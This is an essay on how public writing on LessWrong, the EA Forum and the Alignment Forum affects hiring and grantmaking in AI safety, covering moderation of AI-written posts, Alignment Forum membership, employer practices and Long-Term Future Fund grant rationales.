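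An established author objected that the rule would force him to label several popular posts, and that readers would take the label as a sign of junk. Two moderators answered that those posts looked fine, and one of them offered to let authors skip the labels if they asked staff to check a post first. Another moderator wanted stricter rules, and said he would trust someone to publish AI text only if they had written, or obviously could write, several posts with over 100 karma. Known authors can therefore negotiate, while newcomers with the same habits are rejected automatically. Using past work as evidence is sensible, but it gives people who already have a reputation another advantage.

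The automatic checks may also catch people who wrote every word themselves. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member who read through rejected posts to learn the rules was surprised by how many moderators had turned down as AI-written or suspected of it. The writer supported the ban but worried about borderline cases. In 2025 a moderator found AI text much harder to recognise than a month or two earlier, and expected that people would soon be unable to identify it. An unknown author who is wrongly judged to have used AI has no earlier posts to show their usual style.

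The EA Forum has a similar problem. Sarah Cheng announced on behalf of its moderators that they were adopting LessWrong's automatic limits on how often users with low karma or recent downvotes can post. She mentioned new users who posted a lot of poor AI-generated content. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly with long, vague titles. The reader wanted to give new writers a chance but had learned that a long, complicated post by a new user with no upvotes was usually AI-written. Readers like this one may therefore skip an able newcomer's long first post without opening it.

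### The Alignment Forum's gate

The Alignment Forum relies much more on personal trust. Its members, who numbered between 50 and 100 according to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), post and comment there without review. Their writing also appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it.

Alignment Forum karma comes from members' votes. LessWrong shows a main score that combines karma from both sites and a secondary score for the Alignment Forum alone, while the Alignment Forum shows only the Alignment Forum score. A post with a main score of 200 and an Alignment Forum score of 15 has probably pleased general readers more than specialists. The Alignment Forum score is the better guide for an employer who wants to know what alignment researchers think, though it may rest on only a few votes.

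Since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit work directly. The process is:

1. The post or comment appears on LessWrong at once, where anyone can read and discuss it and the author can edit it.
2. It enters a review queue for the Alignment Forum, and administrators decide within three days. They may take the reaction on LessWrong into account, especially if several members have joined the discussion.
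3. If they accept it, the author can answer comments on it directly. If they reject it, they give a reason of at least one sentence.

After submitting, non-members see a notice, Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, that repeats the three-day promise and says where to find their pending submissions.

Membership is by invitation. Administrators watch both sites and may invite someone if members regularly promote their LessWrong posts and comments. According to the FAQ, even professional alignment researchers who do very good work should expect an offer only after several existing members are excited to see what they write.

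### A refusal in 2021

The direct submission route followed a public complaint. A doctoral student who worked on interpretability and a co-author who was already a member had spent months writing a survey of the field, summarizing 70 papers. The student applied for membership twice in 2020 and again before the survey came out in April 2021, but never received an answer. The co-author contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting on LessWrong and waiting for promotion. Instead, they posted the survey from the co-author's account. The student then couldn't reply to comments on a post that carried his name, because the software gave that right only to the main author.

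After publication, the co-author asked again. The moderator declined to promote the student to membership, and added that nobody on the team was responsible for such decisions and that he didn't want to make one alone. The student published an account of this and asked for public standards and for moderators people could reach and hold to account. He worried that other machine-learning researchers would take the field less seriously if they found its forum closed to them.

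An administrator apologised and agreed that the site's explanations were poor. He wrote that the team accepted almost no applications but used them to inform its next round of invitations. It invited only people it trusted who had a long record of good alignment work. He compared members to curators, or to a journal's editors, because they can promote anyone's writing, and pointed out that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members. He also promised to fix a bug in how the software treated co-authors.

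He also told the student that the team had considered him and decided he didn't yet meet the standard. But he conceded that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, because people in that area could publish in ordinary computer-science venues and he had not followed their work closely. He thought he might feel silly about the decision if the team looked into it properly.

That admission is the best evidence in the case that the screening can miss capable people. The student had a public survey, an academic record and a member as co-author, but the people judging him didn't know his subject well. Published criteria might not have changed the result, but they would have let him point out that the team was judging interpretability work by another area's standards, or decide sooner to put his effort elsewhere.

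### Trust and its costs

The founders chose a closed site because almost all the researchers they consulted said the comments on open forums were so poor that they wouldn't take part in one. The administrator considered the filter nearly the whole value of the site to these researchers. The filter also helps outsiders, because a promoted comment reaches researchers who would never have read it on an open site.

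He compared the Alignment Forum favourably with academic publishing because anyone could post on LessWrong and get an answer within hours, which is much easier than getting a paper into a journal or getting a reply from a paper's authors. The student replied that anyone may submit to a conference, and that he had found it easier to get a safety paper accepted at one and discuss it there than to get his survey onto the Alignment Forum. Another researcher said that both sides had been using "openness" to cover both reading and writing. In this researcher's view, the Alignment Forum had made alignment research much easier to read than most academic discussion, but academics would not see it as a place where they could write.

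Poor explanation caused part of the problem. Visitors who weren't logged in saw a comment box they couldn't use. Even a regular user didn't know that members and administrators promoted comments from LessWrong. The administrator said he answered questions sent through the site's chat button within a day and got only one or two promotion requests a month. The student hadn't known the button existed, and his co-author had switched it off years earlier.

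In practice, fewer people promoted content than the membership figure suggests. One member wrote that he had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's posts, and the administrator confirmed that a few users did almost all the promoting. Another administrator had once described three usual ways to become a member: writing LessWrong comments that others promoted, being known to him for good alignment work, or attending an event whose participants the team thought should get membership. He had recently approved three or four people before a writing day at a summer programme for alignment researchers. Someone who lived far from these events and worked in an area the administrators didn't follow had to rely on getting their LessWrong comments promoted.

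One of the forum's designers explained how the criteria had become so vague. The team wanted very high standards but struggled to say who met them, so it tried to make membership matter as little as possible by letting everyone else post on LessWrong. He admitted that this was "not working very well at all". He feared that an open forum would fill up with weak comments and that closing it again would be harder than opening it. Even so, he came to think that outsiders needed more direct access.

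The student proposed trial memberships. The administrator objected that people resent losing something they have had, even when they know from the start that it may be temporary. He also opposed a submission queue, saying that writers would spend dozens of hours on a post before learning whether it was acceptable. He thought explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff. The student answered that a one-sentence reason should cause less anger than no reason, if people knew not to expect more.

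The team adopted nearly that compromise within months. It added the queue, the three-day limit and the one-sentence reasons, and published every submission on LessWrong immediately so that writers' effort would not be wasted. Outsiders could now ask for a decision, but the standard for membership stayed as vague as before. In August 2026 the FAQ still had its 2021 wording, including the count of 50 to 100 members and the warning that this group would not grow quickly. Commenters had pointed out that the FAQ's reading list was out of date and contained nothing on interpretability.

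## Do employers hire on the strength of public writing?

Public writing can help a job applicant at four points in hiring. Someone at an organisation may read a post and invite its author to apply. A screener may notice the post on a CV and advance the applicant to the next round. The applicant may submit it as a writing sample. When two finalists do equally well, the employer may choose the one whose work they already know. AI safety employers have said a lot about invitations and CVs, less about writing samples, and almost nothing about tiebreaks between finalists.

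### Invitations to apply

Marius Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that several people and organisations had approached him about jobs or projects, and that almost all of them had named one of his blog posts as the reason. He was looking back on his experience of both applying for jobs and interviewing applicants. In 2022, while doing a doctorate in machine learning, he had applied for several AI safety jobs, expecting to find one easily, but got rejections. He then started Apollo Research, which works on detecting deception in AI models, and conducted between 70 and 100 job interviews in 2023.

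Most people who write about the value of posting are guessing at what an employer noticed, but the people who contacted Hobbhahn told him what they had noticed. He was also a doctoral student in the right subject, though, and the same post by someone with no research background might not have brought the same messages.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, ignored people's EA Forum history entirely when hiring, according to someone from the organisation who commented in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023), a Forum discussion of anonymous posting. A colleague, not speaking officially, said that an excellent post would probably help its author get invited to apply, but that people were invited for much less. The colleague added that the author would have no advantage once invited, because the hiring process relied heavily on test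 tasks.

Invitations matter most for jobs that nobody advertises. One field-builder, who works on bringing people into AI safety, guessed that employers fill 30% to 50% of paid jobs in the movement without an open hiring round. A commenter put the share above 80% for senior jobs and at about 20% for junior ones. These estimates are impressions, but if they are roughly right, experienced people who are unknown in the field miss most openings at their level. A post is one way to become known, but the field-builder mostly listed personal routes: referrals, volunteering that turned into paid work, and small contracts that began with a meeting at a conference.

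### The first look at a CV

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, encourages applicants to show their writing when they apply. An earlier hiring page, *Join the team*, said the company valued "direct evidence of ability" and told applicants to put independent research, an insightful blog post or substantial open-source work at the top of their CVs. A newer page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, repeats this advice almost word for word. It also says that about half the technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning and about half have PhDs. Applicants can infer that a screener will look at a blog post, but they can't tell how much weight it carries compared with a doctorate or a job at another AI company.

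A survey of employers suggests the same. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey of 38 people who run leading organisations in the field, which Barnes and a colleague conducted for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It asked whom they expected to hire, how applicants could build their skills and which qualities were hardest to find. 80,000 Hours' write-up, *Survey results* (2025), calls work done in public one of the best ways to show employers that an applicant can do the job and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable".

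BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers. They had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. According to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, they wanted people with a strong track record, which could come from years of professional experience or from a few impressive projects. Projects are the quicker route for a newcomer, who might finish one in a summer. Neither survey followed applicants to see who got the jobs, so the findings show only whom employers say they would like to hire.

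Hobbhahn used an imaginary example to explain why a project helps. Two people apply for a job in interpretability. Both have a decent background in machine learning and sensible research ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project, published the code and written a report. The employer can judge that person's technical skill directly, and also learns that they finish things and probably enjoy this kind of work enough to want more of it. Hobbhahn thinks those three months make a huge difference, even though the two candidates share about five years of similar education.

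In this example, the employer judges the author mainly on the project and learns about it through the report. Three months of well-received essays on when advanced AI will arrive would give the employer much less evidence of whether the author can run an experiment.

How much a screener learns from such evidence depends on what else they have. Hobbhahn had suggested that an applicant whom employers reject without an interview clearly isn't ready, and should build skills for about six months before trying again. A mentor at MATS, the research fellowship, disagreed, having read many CVs and found the process very noisy because screeners easily give too much weight to credentials they recognise. The mentor's own applicants do a ten-hour task, which reveals much more than a CV, so many who look mediocre on paper get in and others who look strong do not. A good public project could help an applicant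 who looks mediocre on paper get past an employer who reads only CVs, but the same person would have a chance without it if everyone took the test.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has gone further towards judging applicants by tests. Its *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* reports that impressive CVs did "a surprisingly bad job of predicting work test performance". Its recruiters try to hide applicants' names from the people grading them. One recruiter replaced cover letters with typed answers in a form because the letters' formatting made names difficult to hide. A link to a signed blog would also reveal the applicant's name, so a recruiter who wants blind grading has to remove the link or withhold it until the grading is over.

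### A post as a writing sample

A post can help most directly when the applicant submits it as part of the application. Rethink Priorities has in the past asked applicants for writing samples and graded them. The person who said the organisation ignored Forum history accepted that an applicant could submit a Forum post, and that a great one could then directly affect the decision. They were replying to a user who could hardly believe that the organisation would hire someone to study invertebrates without looking at that person's brilliant post on whether mealworms suffer. So Rethink Priorities would grade the mealworm post if the applicant submitted it, but wouldn't search the applicant's profile for it or count its votes.

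One EA Forum user said that posting had helped them get research internships. They had discussed the organisations' research in their posts and then used the posts as writing samples. The posts showed both that the user could write and that they had read and understood the employers' work.

A work test shows what someone can do with a given problem in a given time, and its advantage is that everyone does the same task. Open Philanthropy usually sets two or three, each resembling work the new employee might do. Early tests check basic abilities such as writing, while later ones allow a wider range of approaches. An employer reading a blog post doesn't know whether it took five hours or fifty, or how much friends improved it. The author also chose the subject. A post therefore shows what someone can do at their best.

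Tests can also cover skills that an essay can't show. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by a hiring manager and grantmaker, argues that tests work even for jobs that depend on dealing with people, such as advising at 80,000 Hours, and that the best ones often include a conversation.

But tests take applicants' time. Someone who does a four-hour test for each of ten employers spends a full working week on them, often without pay. One commenter wondered how much more an employer learns from a test of four to eight hours than from a test of one or two hours, a short interview and perhaps an existing piece of work. A good post saves time because its author can send it to all ten employers.

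### Choosing between finalists

No employer in these accounts describes hiring someone because a blog post broke a tie between candidates. It could easily happen, because employers decide on little information. Hobbhahn estimated that they have a CV and three to ten hours of interviews, and that safety teams at technology companies probably get more than 100 applications per position. Even a top-five candidate is more likely to get a rejection than an offer.

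One EA Forum user gave a reason why a public record might tip the balance. Employers start out pessimistic about applicants, and would often prefer someone they know to be very good to several people who may be better on average but are hard to verify. To see how this works, suppose an employer scores ability out of 100 and considers anyone below 60 a bad hire. Two finalists both look like 75 after their interviews. The employer has read one finalist's work for years, so the uncertainty about that person has a standard deviation of 10 points. For the other it is 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of a bad hire are

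$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{60-75}{10}\right)\approx 7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{60-75}{20}\right)\approx 23\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A cautious employer picks the familiar writer, although the two are equally good on the evidence. The field-builder's account suggests that many employers are cautious: organisations dread having to dismiss someone, partly because funders may take it as a sign of bad management.

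Hobbhahn put much less weight on being known. He warned people against joining projects for the visibility or building a network to get a job they couldn't do. He thought skilled interviewers quickly find the limits of what a candidate knows, and that few people could pass for a good machine-learning engineer for an hour without being one. Whenever he learned who had got a job he wanted, often someone he knew, he could see that they suited it better. This is more convincing from a rejected applicant than from an employer praising its own hiring process. But he had seen the process work for people he already knew, and he would find it much harder to notice a strong but unknown applicant whom a screener had turned away.

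### What applicants report

Many applicants who fail early suspect that employers want something besides skill. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy, who called the move into AI safety their most complicated career change. A field-builder blamed a lack of "context", meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, people and history. He described a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and couldn't see why. After attending an effective altruism conference, the applicant told him they now understood why they had failed.

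He listed reading, writing and discussion on the EA Forum and LessWrong among the signs of context. So a post can help someone who is already competent by showing that they know what an organisation's staff worry about and which arguments the staff have already heard. He expected this to matter most for strategy, theoretical research, fundraising and management, and less for experimental research, operations or communications.

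*Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* (2026) describes the same difficulty from the recruiting side. Its author, a former Google employee, invited laid-off tech workers to talk about careers in AI safety and received 27 requests for calls within a day. Many callers took AI safety to mean keeping harmful content off a platform or protecting teenagers from chatbots. After about 11 calls, the author thought it was hard to convince people as deeply as employers might want unless they already thought like effective altruists or longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. Some still progressed, and by July one candidate had reached the late interview stages for an operations job.

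Employers differ on how much familiarity with the AI safety community they require. A hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group told the field-builder that applicants needed to take the risks seriously and to have thought about the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon, but didn't need to know the community's vocabulary, leading figures or events. The manager believed that safety groups had hired too much from their own circle, and so had tried to recruit more widely. Someone at Rethink Priorities had privately doubted whether its hiring process could distinguish people who understood the problems from people who had learned to recite the right phrases. A member of the organisation replied that such concerns weighed on them a lot. Fluent forum posts would not solve this problem, because people learn the phrases on forums.

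A satirical April Fools' Day post on the EA Forum recommends the site over LinkedIn for personal branding. It jokingly advises users to announce that their confidence in some claim has risen from 60% to 68%, to publish frameworks instead of opinions, and to write more than 3,000 words so that readers assume there is an insight somewhere. Its underlying complaint is that organisations put applicants through three months of tests and interviews and then hire somebody they already knew. Satire can't show how often this happens, but the complaint fits the field-builder's guess about jobs that employers fill through their networks.

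Unsuccessful applicants write less about their experience. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* is one such applicant's account of 20 applications to effective altruist organisations. The applicant found the repeated rejections hard to bear and says they could breed resentment. Only four of the 20 hiring processes paid for the applicant's time.

### Would the writers have got the jobs anyway?

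A link between posts and jobs can be misleading, as the example of Rethink Priorities shows. The person who said Rethink Priorities ignored Forum history also pointed out that several of the EA Forum's highest-karma users worked there. They explained that people who write very good posts usually do very well on test tasks too. An outsider who compared its staff list with the karma rankings would conclude that karma gets people hired, even if nobody involved in hiring had looked at a Forum profile.

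The effect can be large. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 200 are strong and 800 are weaker. Half the strong applicants and 100 of the weaker ones have published something good. The employer reads none of it and hires by a test that 20% of strong applicants and 1% of weaker ones pass.

| | Writers | Non-writers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Weaker applicants | 100 | 700 |
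| Hired | 21 | 27 |
| Share hired | 10.5% | 3.4% |

Writers get jobs three times as often, and their posts had nothing to do with it.

A second distortion is that people who get a job through a post are more likely to mention it. Suppose 200 people publish hoping for an internship and 10 get one. If half of the successful writers describe their experience online but only 2% of the others do, readers will find about five successes and four failures. Posting will seem to work more than half the time, when the true figure is 5%. People whom posting didn't help are even less likely to respond when someone asks on a forum how it has helped people's careers, as in the thread with the internship story.

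Invitations are the exception, since someone who applies only because an employer read their post and contacted them would not otherwise have been a candidate in that round. Writing may also help even if no employer reads it. A career adviser at 80,000 Hours recommends publishing partly because criticism helps people improve at their work faster. Blogging may therefore help someone pass a blind test whose graders have never seen the blog.

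A fair comparison would need to include every applicant, even those rejected, with a record of what each had published before applying and a measure of ability that doesn't depend on reputation, such as a blind test score. Researchers could then compare writers and non-writers with the same score. That would remove the error in the table, but it would also leave out any benefit applicants got from becoming more skilled through writing. If screeners favour writers, the writers who pass the first screen will include some with weaker CVs, so comparing only the applicants who passed would make writing look less useful than it was.

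A better test would be an experiment in which an employer hides links to public writing on a random half of applications before the first screen. If applicants with visible links got more interviews, the writing would be the cause. The employer could then compare later test scores to see whether screeners who had seen the writing chose better candidates or just better-known ones.

No single hiring round could answer the question. *Hiring retrospective*, from Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, reports about 145 applications and one hire for a research communicator role. Suppose visible writing doubled the chance of a job from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 2,300 applicants with visible writing and 2,300 without, by the standard formula at a 5% significance level. That is about 32 rounds of that size.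 Interviews are more common than hires, so a study of them would need fewer applicants. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of applicants interviewed would take about 290 in each group, or four rounds.

Employers who already grade work tests blind hold much of the data needed to answer this question. Public data on vacancies can't replace it, because job advertisements don't show who was hired. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, for example, examines the skills that AI safety and security employers asked for in three years of advertisements up to March 2026.

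### Cheap text and costly evidence

AI-written text can reduce what an employer learns from a post. In the imaginary pool of 1,000 applicants, half of the 200 people with good posts were strong, compared with a fifth of all applicants, so a good post was useful evidence. If AI tools raise the number of weaker applicants with equally good-looking posts from 100 to 400, only 100 of the 500 writers are strong. That is a fifth, so an applicant with a good post is no more likely to be strong than any other applicant.

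No employer has published figures that show how far this has gone, and some welcome limited AI help. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks candidates to draft their CVs and application answers themselves, then lets them refine the text with Claude. The company says it wants to see their real experience, and it evidently isn't trying to measure how polished their prose is.

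Evidence that an employer can check should be more reliable. Hobbhahn's candidate with the three-month project can explain in an interview why one experiment failed and what they tried next. But these interviews take an expert's time, and a screener with 145 applications can't give each applicant an hour.

Work tests that people do at home are also vulnerable to cheating. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, once replied to an applicant who had admitted cheating on one. He said the organisation had tried a system to verify how long applicants spent, but the system forced them to finish in one sitting and made them anxious. He said Rethink Priorities preferred to check in advance that its time limits were reasonable, and was experimenting with explicit honour codes. Employers who can't detect extra time will find it even harder to detect answers written by AI.

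Older posts remain better evidence of a candidate's ability. An employer can be fairly sure that the candidate wrote a good technical post from 2020 themselves, because no AI could have written it then. Someone entering the field in 2026 has no posts from that time to show.

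## Do grantmakers fund on the strength of public writing?

Employers seldom explain why they chose a particular applicant, but the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained its choices at length. The fund ran from 2017 to 2026 and gave small grants to individuals and new projects, in its later years mostly for work on risks from AI. EA Funds, the part of CEA that ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In 2019 the fund's managers published a rationale for nearly every grant, usually written by the manager who most favored it.

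Oliver Habryka, who was also running LessWrong, wrote most of the long grant reports. He said he was trying to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even where other reasons would have been easier to defend in public. This makes the reports unusually good evidence, though they are still his own account of his thinking.

### Grants that cite posts

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, received $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. In the fund's report *April 2019* (2019), Habryka praised how Turner had entered the field. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked readers what to study, and started on an open problem long before finishing the usual background reading. He then wrote up a method for limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings.

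Habryka thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and said that without their enthusiasm he would probably have refused the grant or offered less. Turner's public record convinced Habryka that Turner was independent and wrote clearly, but not that the research was worth funding.

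John Wentworth received $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction. One of the main reasons Habryka (2019) gave for the grant was that Wentworth posted often on the Alignment Forum and had drawn substantial, favourable comments from several top researchers. Only members can comment there directly, so a grantmaker could see what specialists thought without contacting them. Wentworth also had strong testimonials and had impressed researchers at a MIRI summer programme.

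Habryka looked most closely at the writing of Jess Whittlestone, whose $75,080 grant for AI policy research was the largest in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). He read two of her papers and her blog, and called the blog one of the main reasons he was excited about the grant. He found good points in all three of her posts on AI, and independent thinking throughout. He also held some of the content against her, including a view of bioethics that he considered too favourable. He believed the other managers supported her mainly because they had known her work for years.

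The fund can also learn about a group it barely knows from the group's public writing. In the April round, it gave $50,000 to the team behind Kocherga, a community space in Moscow that charges visitors for their time there. Habryka gathered from the team's LessWrong post that they could run events, support themselves financially and maintain a culture of careful thinking. He also considered the wider Russian community's translations and a successful crowdfunding campaign. He wanted to talk to the organisers before making more grants of this kind.

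None of these four rationales mentions a karma score. Ozzie Gooen, an applicant who received $70,000 for forecasting software, did list upvotes on LessWrong among his short-term measures of success. Habryka praised him for writing up his ideas so that others could build on them, but did not mention the upvotes.

### References and friendships

Other grants in the same reports were not based on public writing. Connor Flexman, who was living in the same house as Habryka, received $20,000 for independent research. Habryka admitted that he had not seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgment and competence. He relied on his own and other people's impressions, and on a strong recommendation from a researcher who wanted to work with Flexman.

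Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for three researchers in April. He gave nearly the same reasons for all three, saying that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He had founded a company with one of them, Anand Srinivasan. In August, Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who was living with him, and $20,000 for Alexander Siegenfeld, a friend since university.

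The fund disclosed these connections. Managers flagged possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, their colleagues decided whether they should withdraw from the vote, and any manager could veto a grant. Habryka also added a second assessment of Lynn, citing Lynn's success in mathematics competitions and help with summer programmes. These checks may stop a manager from rewarding a friend who does poor work, but they don't help a stranger who is as good as the applicants the managers know.

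In his rationale for Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant to research AI forecasting, Habryka explained why being known mattered. He had read a little of her work and liked it, but said this was not why he recommended the grant. She already belonged to the network of people working on catastrophic risks. He thought an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand that community and show they could be trusted. Good posts might shorten that time, though he didn't claim this.

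By a rough count, ten of the 15 rationales from November 2019 cite testimonials, referrals or feedback from people outside the fund. Only two, those for Wentworth and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, cite the grantee's online writing. Van Nostrand received $19,000 to study how people become competent in unfamiliar fields, and Habryka mentioned her long record of writing about effective altruism and rationality, as well as her research for clients. The two grants made up about a tenth of the $466,000 awarded. Most of the 15 rationales are only a paragraph long, so managers may have read posts they didn't mention.

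### The writers who had not applied

An EA Forum user noticed the same pattern in the April and August rounds. As far as they could tell, only Turner and one other person among the independent AI safety researchers had much of an online presence. The user would have preferred to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five, including Wentworth.

Habryka replied that he shared this preference but that few such people applied. Zhu had found some of the grantees by networking. One of the five said the fund had turned down their earlier, half-hearted application, which they made before they had any public posts. They still had no references because they knew few researchers. They suspected that people who write online tend to be isolated, since people with knowledgeable colleagues can get feedback in conversation. If so, a fund that relies on references will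 miss some of the people who benefit most from writing publicly.

Wentworth's grant came in the next round. Another of the five, Evan Hubinger, later became one of the fund's managers. Both outcomes fit Habryka's claim that the fund welcomed active contributors once they came forward, though neither shows that the forum discussion changed anyone's mind. A researcher in the same discussion explained the gap differently, saying that most alignment researchers post little or nothing on the forums. He also expected Habryka to be biased towards people who used LessWrong.

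### Manifund asks an anonymous critic

Funders can also use public writing to choose whose advice to seek. Manifund is a platform where people with their own pools of money choose which listed projects to fund. While Manifund was considering a funding request from Apollo Research, someone from the platform asked what Omega thought of Apollo. Omega is an anonymous team that had published two critiques of AI safety organisations, and the question was posted as a public comment under one of its posts.

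Omega had been choosing organisations that had received more than $10 million, and Apollo was too new to qualify. The person from Manifund wanted an opinion anyway, because Apollo might become a major research group within a few years.

Funders normally decide how far to trust a referee from the referee's job and past work. To judge Omega, Manifund had two critiques and the discussion beneath them. The comment shows that this was enough for Manifund to want Omega's opinion, but not that the opinion affected the grant. A reputation on a forum can also matter to someone who never posted there, since the critics' standing could have helped or hurt Apollo's application.

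### Applying in 2026

These decisions moved elsewhere when the LTFF closed. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explained that the managers had other valuable work to do and that CEA's legal and reputational constraints had made unusual grants difficult. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

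The new fund takes applications at any time, does not require an introduction, and will typically make grants below $150,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had also been open to newcomers, and in its 2025 call for applications it listed "independent researchers and writers" among the people it frequently funded. EA Funds is hiring a grantmaker for the new fund who knows the AI field well enough to have their own views. Someone like that has probably read posts by some of the applicants, whether or not the applicants submit them.

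Most of the LTFF's leftover money will pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka recently started. It uses the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. If one funder is giving away $15 million and another $5 million, the first pays $75,000 of a $100,000 project and the second pays $25,000.

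Under this system, donors don't need to know an applicant. One evaluator who has read the applicant's work can rank it highly, and donors who rely on that evaluator will then fund it. The first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The head of the organisation that runs LessWrong will thus also run a major funding platform, and he plans to take part in its first round. Lightcone has waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement welcomed the waiver but said that bias in who gets the money matters more, because in such a small field many applicants will be friends or former colleagues of the funders. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

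The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for which the S-Process was developed, has a separate "Fairness Track" in its 2026 round that may help unknown applicants. Its three evaluators review every application and can recommend $2 million to $4 million in grants, though they may still find a familiar name easier to trust. SFF has also added themed rounds for kinds of work it may not have supported before.

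Outsiders see much less of the reasoning behind grants than they did in 2019. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka wrote that his rationales were somewhat less detailed than in earlier reports. He had also hoped to publish longer ones for the previous round, but the pandemic had disrupted his plans and he had decided to spend less time on the fund. A year or so later, EA Funds told applicants that it could make anonymous grants without reporting them publicly. More recently, a post on the EA Forum described applications that the LTFF had narrowly accepted or rejected, but fictionalised them so that readers couldn't identify anyone.

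The Transformative AI Fund plans to reverse some of this. It will list most grants in a public database and publish quarterly reports explaining a representative selection. It will include private grants only in overall totals.

### Paying for work already done

A grantmaker who funds a research plan has to guess how the work will turn out, whereas prize judges can read the finished piece first. The EA Forum has awarded prizes for posts, and Manifund offers impact certificates, which let a funder pay for the good done by a completed project. Stag Lynn hoped to work on such certificates in 2019, partly to clarify who had contributed to a successful project.

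Prizes put the risk on the writer. If a report takes 200 hours and has a one-in-ten chance of winning $5,000, the expected payment is $500, or $2.50 an hour. People with savings or a salary can afford to try, but someone who needs to pay rent needs a grant in advance. A grantmaker will then look for earlier work as evidence, which again favors people who could afford to write without being paid.

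Past work can also earn a writer money for new projects. The LTFF gave Eli Tyre $30,000 for future work because of his record of useful projects, including an analysis of birth order among mathematicians. He had done these over several years, and they were too small for anyone to have set up proper pay. Habryka wanted Tyre to be able to hire contractors and pay other people for their help.

### Is it good evidence?

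Reading public work saves a grantmaker time, because it doesn't require arranging a call and specialists may have already pointed out the work's mistakes. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. Spending one hour on each would have taken a full-time person 22 weeks, and most of the managers had other jobs.

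Donors can check the evidence too. Anyone could read Whittlestone's blog and decide that Habryka had overrated it, but nobody could check what Zhu had learned from his conversations. Authors also have much less control over who comments on a forum post than over which testimonials they publish. Habryka put little weight on the 60 or so testimonials published by Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, because none contained anything negative.

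But a reader may reward the style of the writing along with the thinking. Habryka compared the feel of Whittlestone's blog to the work of Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the reasoning methods popular on LessWrong. He may have been recognising careful thought, but an equally careful writer trained in bioethics might not have reminded him of anyone he admired. Language creates a similar problem. Habryka knew of no major insights from the Russian community, and suspected this was because he couldn't hear about them in English.

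Applicants can also learn what a grantmaker likes. In August 2019, Habryka said he was unsure whether he wanted people to aim too closely at what excited him. He also warned, in discussion of the same grant round, that when people can gain money or prestige by gaming a system, some of them will. If a fund's managers are known to read LessWrong, applicants have a reason to write what LessWrong readers like, and language models have made that easier.

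Posts and references can also amount to the same evidence twice. Suppose one applicant in five would do good work. Good applicants are three times as likely as others to have well-received posts, and three times as likely to get a strong reference. If the referee has worked with the applicant and judges independently of the posts, the odds that an applicant with both is good are

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 3\times 3=\frac{9}{4},$$

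which is a probability of 69%. If the referee knows the applicant only through the posts, the reference adds almost nothing. The odds are then about $\frac{3}{4}$, or 43%. Wentworth had researchers' comments on his posts and testimonials from researchers, but he had also met some researchers in person, so his case probably falls between the two. A grantmaker can find out by asking referees how they know the applicant.

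### What funders' records could show

No published figures compare the success rates of applicants with and without a forum record. The LTFF made 34 grants from 211 applications (16%) in 2020 and 263 from 878 (30%) in the year to March 2023, but these totals don't separate regular forum writers from other applicants. Even if they did, writers might succeed more often because they were better researchers, just as good writers may do well on an employer's blind test.

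The detailed rationales can't fill this gap, because the fund wrote them almost entirely for applications it wanted to support. They show when a post helped someone get a grant, but not how often a grantmaker turned down an applicant after reading their posts, or how many good writers missed out on a grant because they lacked a reference.

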